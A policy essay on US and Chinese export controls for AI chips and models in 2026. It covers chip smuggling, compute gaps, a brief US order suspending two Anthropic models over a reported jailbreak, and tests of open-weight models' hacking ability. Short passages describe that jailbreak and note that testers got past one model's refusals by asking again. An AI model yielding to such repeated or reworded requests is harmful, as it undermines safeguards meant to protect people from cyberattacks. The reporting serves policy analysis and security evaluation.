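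Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many they approve. The rule exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

A second provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they are making for a foreign designer is not a controlled AI chip. Officials had reason for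 concern, because Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million pieces of advanced silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The controls have some gaps. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

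### How much computing power Chinese developers have

By recent estimates, American firms have several times as much computing power as Chinese firms. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at about ten to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at nine to one in October 2026. The following month, Dan Wang estimated roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and thought American developers were six to nine months ahead.

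*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use. It estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027 from 6 to 12. In this scenario, the US government stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. If the American total is about the same either way, roughly half of the computing power that Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 depends on smuggling, unlicensed renting and those licences.

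American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that both limited capital and the controls hold back Chinese developers. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### Smuggling

Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. An H100 needs a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, or fewer of a newer chip that draws more power. That is comparable to the 890,000 chips that the H200 rule would have allowed.

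Nanos and colleagues take their public evidence from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records going to China. The figures can differ because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it first goes. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The same category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, so the mismatch alone does not prove smuggling. But the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. They leave out chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent. Their total of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private sources, which outsiders cannot check.

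Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

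### What Chinese developers report

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with two leading Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

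One of these sources attributed part of Z.AI's delay to American developers becoming better at preventing distillation, which had already held up GLM-5.5. The rule was only a week old when the article appeared, and existing data centre customers still had almost three months to get a licence, but suppliers had begun to react. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

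Larger companies have made similar statements in public. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next model, and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth for a year before a recovery in 2028. It quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who blames the chip controls. Companies, like laboratory directors, may blame an embargo for delays they caused themselves, but admitting a shortage does not help them with investors.

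### How many months the controls have added

Analysts usually estimate the whole lag, not the part that the controls caused. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* comes closest to separating them. The project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together these figures give:

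compute gap ≈ 4 (spending) × 1.6 (price) = 6.4

Without the controls, American companies would still have had about four times as much computing power as Chinese companies, rather than 6.4 times. Chinese computing power would have to double about 2.7 times to close the actual gap, and the controls account for 0.7 of a doubling, or about a quarter of the total. If China's lag is proportional to the number of doublings, the controls also account for about a quarter of the lag. The AI Futures Project puts China three to six months behind, and Wang's upper figure is nine, so the controls would account for roughly one to two months.

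No source states this figure, and it is probably too low. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount if they could have bought freely, but they might have spent much more. The controls also affect where researchers work. Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to American companies partly because they can use more computing power there.

The November rule could add more delay. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Since √3.5 is about 1.9, research speed in this estimate grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If strict enforcement halved Chinese computing power, as in Rhodium's scenario for 2027, Chinese research would run at about 70% of its former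 speed, and Chinese developers would fall about three and a half months further behind each year.

This estimate is probably high. The same method, applied to a 60% price difference since October 2022, gives a lag of ten months by now from the controls alone, which is longer than the whole lag that Wang or the AI Futures Project reports. Chinese developers must have made up much of the loss, probably by distilling American models and using published methods. Distillation is now getting harder too, so they may recover less in future. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, suggests that if they lost access to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together, the American lead would grow from between three and six months to about nine.

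### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics, the best known of whom is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to develop the chips it can no longer buy. In Rhodium Group's summary of this view, tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia would also earn a great deal from selling chips to China.

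Critics of the controls have evidence from both chips and models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained recent models on a few thousand H800s, using software techniques to make up for the chips' slower connections. It adds that Chinese companies already make an older type of the fast memory that AI chips need, had plans to ship the next type by 2026, and sell home-grown AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. These chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but the paper finds little evidence that such a gap would last long. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) accepts that the controls raised costs but argues that they also encouraged Chinese developers to build models that need less computing. A more recent example is Z.AI's GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters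 that the company says can match models about three or four times as large because of a new design.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks because the H800 was an American chip that Nvidia sold legally. It shows that the first limits were too loose, but it is less evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips. More efficient training also helps any developer that learns the method, and a company with seven times as many chips can use it on all of them. Part of Huawei's early output was not made in Chinese factories, because Huawei had two million pieces of silicon from TSMC.

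It is also hard to know how much of China's chipmaking effort the controls caused. The Chinese government turned away the H20 when it was available, which suggests that it wanted its own industry whatever Washington let it buy. But the critics' argument has precedents, such as the 1962 embargo on steel pipe, which led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making. Losing access to American chips may likewise lead the Chinese government to subsidise chip factories more heavily and make Chinese companies more willing to buy from them.

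Rhodium Group projects the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 under different scenarios. In the first, the United States lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies.

| Policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves China further behind at either rate of growth, but critics claim that enforcement would itself change the rate. If it turned slow growth into fast growth, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, though strict enforcement would still have made the 2027 ratio 12 instead of 7. Nobody has good evidence on how strongly the controls affect the rate, but the effect would have to be about that large to cancel them out by 2030.

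### Training one model and running many

A shortage of chips should limit the number of hacking agents a country can run more than the quality of its best model. A developer trains a model once, so it can concentrate its chips on that job, accept a few weeks' delay, and reduce the computation needed through distillation or better methods. Running the model takes more chips for each additional copy working at the same time. Parrack estimates that halving the chip supply slows research by about 30% but halves the number of agents.

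RAND compares AI systems to employees and argues that computing power determines how many a country can employ. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running models. He thinks this would be enough for several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. His comparison assumes that the owners of American chips would use them for defence, and that defenders gain as much from extra agents as attackers do.

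A small cyber campaign needs few chips. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's hardest range took just over five hours and used about $50 of computing. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip costs about $7 an hour, according to the Business Times, so $50 buys about seven hours on one chip, and each agent would occupy between one and two chips while it worked. A thousand agents would need around 1,300 chips, and 100,000 agents around 130,000. China has enough chips for the first, but the second would use a noticeable share of its supply. A couple of hundred agents would probably fit in a rented data centre below the new rule's threshold.

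A state can also decide who gets the chips it has. The Soviet armed forces got scarce equipment first, and a Chinese intelligence service could likewise get chips before Alibaba's cloud customers. Chip controls are therefore more likely to limit attacks on very large numbers of targets than careful intrusions into a few.

Chip controls do even less against criminals outside China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained. Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) describes how American chips and cloud services already help those models spread. The November rule covers computing power for companies based in China and the other embargoed countries, so a criminal group elsewhere can download a Chinese model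 and rent American chips to run it.

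## The first controls on AI models themselves, 2025 and 2026

To control an already trained model, a government has to regulate either the model's weights or people's use of it over the internet. The United States wrote a rule on weights in January 2025 and cut off hosted access to two models in June 2026. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

### The American weights rule of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, covered model weights as well as chips. It added an entry to the American control list for the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at the precision developers commonly use, so 10,000 of them working at full speed would need:

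10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's full speed, so such a run would take most of a year on 10,000 chips. Only the largest developers could afford one.

A company would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere abroad, and officials would normally have refused it. Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception if they met security conditions.

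The rule exempted published weights, so developers could still release the weights of a model of any size. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This second exemption followed the logic of foreign availability, since withholding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. As a result, the control would cover fewer closed models each time a more powerful open-weight model was released.

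The rule would probably have delayed few buyers, if any, because developers of closed models rarely sell their weights and the rule did not cover hosted access. Its main effect would have been to limit where American companies and their partners could keep copies, for example by keeping them out of foreign data centres with weak security. That would have made the weights harder to steal, but it would have delayed only actors whose fastest way to get a model was theft.

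Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the department formally repealed it in the same November 2026 rule that restricted remote access to chips.

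### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. Other Anthropic models were unaffected.

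Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. A hosted service usually knows a customer's payment details and network address, which show roughly where the customer is but not their nationality. A check based on location would let in a French engineer in Boston and block an American student in Paris. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

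The order was also broader than the usual American rules. A licence requirement normally applies to an item going to certain countries, but this one covered every country, including close allies. The deemed export rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, but Anthropic's description of the order mentions no such exemption.

The government did not publish the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it, according to press reports cited by Just Security, which concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department send an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. Officials may give the notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days.

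The Commerce Department has often used these letters for chips. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it had received one about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, the department announced its first public controls on AI chips. A letter is quick because officials don't have to draft a rule or invite comments, and the company has little chance to object. The 2018 law also exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules on court review of agencies.

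According to Just Security, the power to send these letters covers activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Export regulations also allow similar notices about military and military-intelligence users in a short list of countries. A hacking tool does not fit easily into the weapons category, and most of the people the order excluded are not military or military-intelligence users in those countries.

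### Whether hosted access is an export

The order also raised the question of whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. A customer of a hosted model sends a request and receives text, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. BIS has held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, even though a customer who rents computing power controls far more of what the machine does than someone typing questions to a model. The deemed export rule also gives little support for treating this use as an export, because it lets foreigners in the United States use a finished program as long as they don't see its source code.

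One of the two main arguments on the other side is that a model's answers can contain controlled information. If a model explains how to build a working exploit, the explanation may count as know-how for developing intrusion software, which the Wassenaar entries cover. A government could reasonably require a licence for that answer, but this would not justify blocking a foreign customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

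Second, American law also controls some of the support that American people and companies give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even if nothing crosses a border. Letting such a customer use a powerful hacking model could count as support. But this argument depends on who the customer is, so it would not cover a Canadian accountant or Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

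The government's other actions suggest that it was unsure of its authority. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access to chips, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered that access. In its November 2026 rule, the Department of Commerce then avoided the question by requiring a licence for the chips going into a data centre, without declaring that renting them out was an export. Neither measure was about hosted models, but hosted models raise much the same legal problem.

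If hosted access is not an export, the government can control a closed model only through unusual letters like this one, and a company might successfully challenge them. If it is an export, every American developer could need a licence to serve foreign customers, and officials would have to decide which countries and which models to exempt.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The first public account of the government's reasons came from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to bypass a model's safeguards. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws.

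Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that defenders do this kind of work every day. Before the release, Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

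This is a good reply to the demonstration itself. If GPT-5.5 gives the same help to anyone who asks, removing Fable 5 does not delay people who want it. The reply is weaker against the worry that a more persistent user could have got much more out of the same method.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 resembles the legal test for foreign availability but would fail it, because OpenAI is an American company. The Commerce Department could have restricted GPT-5.5 with a second letter. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. Whatever the motive, controlling only one of several equivalent American suppliers cannot delay anyone for long.

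Anthropic also made the broader objection that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would have to stop nearly all new releases. But Anthropic also expected someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, which is a reason for officials to worry about hosted models in general. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

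### What the eighteen days delayed

The Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June. Granting Anthropic a licence instead would have left the requirement in place for the company's next foreign customer. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre, which advises exporters in southern China, listed the revocation in its *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) a week later.

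The order could therefore have delayed a user of the two models by 18 days at most. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(18/143), or about 1.09, in 18 days. A follower delayed for the whole period would have had models limited to tasks about 8% shorter than the leader's models could complete. The two latest models in AISI's data at the time were ahead of that trend, so the gap may have been a little larger.

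The order delayed most of the actors the government might worry about by less than 18 days. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. Chinese laboratories that wanted to use Fable 5 already relied on false accounts or middlemen, so the order delayed them only by closing those accounts too. Anyone who used the models in the first three days kept what they got from them.

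The estimates below are inferences from this evidence.

| Actor | What they could still use | Likely added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wanted the help shown in the demonstration | GPT-5.5 and other public models | None |
| A criminal group with a better jailbreak for Fable 5 | Weaker models, or rival models with their own safeguards | Up to 18 days |
| A Chinese developer copying Fable 5 by distillation | Answers collected in the first three days, and other American models | Up to 18 days |
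| A state trying to steal the weights | The same methods as before | None |
| Defenders and other ordinary customers | Older Anthropic models and rival models | 18 days |

The order was most effective against ordinary customers, including Americans, whom it was not aimed at. They had no reason to evade it and lost access to the models completely. Some were security teams, which went without Anthropic's newest models for these 18 days, even though Anthropic's own Project Glasswing rests on the idea that defenders benefit from getting strong models early. The American encryption controls had likewise hindered ordinary users more than determined ones.

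The 18-day pause may have reduced a risk without holding anyone back for long, if Anthropic used it to block the jailbreak or officials used it to find out how serious the jailbreak was. Temporary suspensions are much better suited to this than to keeping a capability from a rival state, because a hosted service can shut users out within hours and let them back in once the developer has fixed the problem.

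The order may also have done harm that will take longer to appear. Foreign companies learned that the United States could cut off an American model in an evening, without giving public reasons. That gives them a reason to prefer models they can download and keep, and the strongest of those are Chinese. Nobody appears to have measured whether customers switched because of the order, and many were already moving to Chinese models because of price.

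### Weights as speech

Free-speech law limits the American government's power to control model weights more than its power to control chips. In Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, two courts treated source code as speech, though the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. Someone who wants to publish model weights could argue that weights deserve the same protection, and that requiring a licence before publication is therefore a prior restraint.

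The argument runs roughly as follows. Researchers publish weights to share a scientific result, and others study, test and build on them. The weights are a list of numbers, and the government can't normally forbid someone to publish a list of numbers on the grounds of what readers might do with it. A licensing system for speech must also meet strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and go to court to defend a refusal. An is-informed letter under a law that largely excludes court review would have trouble meeting these conditions.

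Weights, however, are more like object code than source code, because people mostly use them by running them. Nobody can read a file of a trillion numbers and learn what information the model contains. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers read and write source code to explain ideas to one another, and they did not extend their ruling to all software.

Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does even when they accept that it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but held that the law targeted its function and applied a less demanding test. A government defending a licence requirement for model weights would probably use the same reasoning and argue that it is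 regulating a tool for breaking into computers, whatever ideas the file expresses.

The 2025 rule avoided the dispute by exempting published weights, as American export rules already do for published information. The government therefore never required a developer to get permission to publish a model, and no court had to decide whether it could. The exemption also left weak actors free to download published models.

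Hosted access raises the separate free-speech question of whether a model's answers are speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Even if they are not, the American customers cut off as a side effect of the June 2026 order might claim a right to receive information. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before an appeals court can consider it, so the government can use short suspensions without much risk of losing in court. A permanent control would carry more legal risk. Bernstein's case took more than four years to reach an appeals court decision, but a judge can suspend a rule much sooner if it seems likely to be unconstitutional.

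All of this applies only to publishers within reach of American law. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The US government has no power to license what those companies post online, so the argument over free speech has little bearing on these models, and controlling their release is up to China.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China already had a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it (*Announcement No. 48*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

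Two of the new entries deal with hacking. CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026) reports that the ministries plan to prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The spokesperson said such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, military and government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. The American weights rule had no comparable entry and relied on the size of the training run.

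The proposal also has general thresholds for models, agents and computing clusters. An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps. Rong Zhihui, in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, sets out the conditions:

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or an ability that ranks in the world's top ten |
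| Large models offered as a service | Restricted | Trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" |
| Large models offered as a service | Prohibited | Trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" |
| Agents | Restricted | Splitting a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, or coordinating 60 or more agents at once, or using 200 or more outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
| High-performance agents | Prohibited | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
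| Computing clusters | Restricted | 10,000 or more AI chips |

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. The training threshold for models is the same as in the American rule of 2025. That rule would have released a closed model from control once a better open-weight model existed, while China's top-ten test would control a model for being among the best, even if several rivals match it.

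The threshold for agents is to complete at least 90% of the individual steps, which is lower than it may look. If all 20 steps in a chain must work the first time and each succeeds independently, an agent at the threshold finishes the whole chain in only about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). Real agents can retry failed steps, so they do better. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so an agent capable of that kind of intrusion would probably meet the Chinese condition.

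The ministry specified what counts as an export, a question the American government left open. According to CCTV News, a foreign customer who uses a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface is not receiving an export, and neither is someone who runs a small version on their own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but the Chinese developer can get a licence automatically if it uses its own cloud service there.

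These rules suggest that the Chinese government worries about losing technology at least as much as about misuse, because a foreign hacker can still use a restricted model over the internet without a licence. Rong links the proposal to Manus, an AI company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

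The proposed entries were not yet in force when the ministries announced them, but a duty to register was. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it exports any of the listed technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies in these situations:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
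3. The technology's owner, or whoever controls the owner, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The Commerce Ministry notifies the company that it must register.

The company has to name the recipient and the destination and state the technology's use and expected price. It must judge for itself whether the duty applies, and the duty covers exports already under way.

### Whether the Chinese rule covers open-weight releases

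Announcement No. 48 excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters, are therefore exempt. So is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit but is not exempt because it is closed.

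The exclusion does not settle how the proposal treats unpublished models. The ministry's explanation implies that a first release is an export, because it lists open-sourcing AI technology among the cases that will get an automatic licence, more or less as soon as the company files. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also interprets the proposal as excluding models that are already open and automatically approving future open releases.

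Events since October support this reading. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television announced on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered both to release models openly and to license them abroad. The registration took at most six days. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could continue their commercial plans as usual.

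Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, and that anyone can now run the model independently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, well above the draft limit of 2 trillion. If officials treat Moonshot as they treated DeepSeek and MiniMax, it had to register first, but either way the registration duty did not stop the release.

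*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before publishing the model, Moonshot reduced its hacking ability by removing data on hacking. Moonshot presented this as its own decision. Removing the data may have limited misuse more than registration did, since registration leaves the model unchanged.

The Chinese rule therefore adds almost no delay for anyone who wants a downloadable model, beyond the few days that registration takes. The prohibited entry on malicious code might eventually change that. Chinese law does not allow exports of prohibited technology, so an automatic licence can apply only to restricted technology. If officials decided that the prohibited entry covers a general model able to write and alter malicious code, they could forbid the model's open release. The ministry's published explanation does not suggest such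 a broad interpretation, which would cover most strong models.

The Chinese government could also stop approving open releases automatically, and it already learns through registration what companies intend to publish. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for open-source AI and for making AI secure and controllable. Webster notes that observers have been predicting a crackdown since early 2025, while open releases have continued.

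A Chinese ban on open releases would probably cause more delay than any American measure so far, especially for criminals and small states. It would apply only to future models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessors are already public.

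## How soon downloadable models match closed ones at hacking

Chinese developers can still publish model weights, so anyone who cannot buy a closed model can wait for an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. In 2026 the wait was about four to seven months, which limits how much delay a government can cause by controlling closed models alone.

### Measuring the gap

Testers measure the gap by giving an open-weight model and several closed models the same hacking tasks. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from October performs like a closed model from June, the gap is four months.

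The measured lag depends partly on which dates testers use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so the lag is 12 days longer if testers count to the release of the weights. The choice of closed model matters more. If closed models from April and June perform about equally, the true lag runs from April, and a tester who compares against only the June model will underestimate it. The lag also depends on the skill tested, since a model may be close to the frontier at finding flaws but far behind at writing exploits or moving through a network.

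### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

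AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI counted the steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
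| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model can stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

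US government tests from 2025 are consistent with the older figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on two hacking benchmarks. The model scored 50.5% and 40%, while Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old, scored 66.7% and 46.9%.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Actual costs may differ, because AISI used the open-weight models through other hosting companies. An attacker who lacks the chips to run a large model could also use one through a hosting company, without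 dealing with its developer.

Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies partly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit. The best possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

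Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

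Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten runs. AISI had reported the first closed model to do so in April, so by that measure the gap was about three months. But the best closed models finished the attack in six or seven of ten runs, and Kimi K3 was still far behind them on average, so its overall gap was longer than three months.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, formed a better impression when it ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved several challenges in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting public exploits. This is compatible with its poor score on ExploitBench, where a model has to build the exploit itself. (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*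 suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.)

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, launched the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. GLM-5.3 also found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

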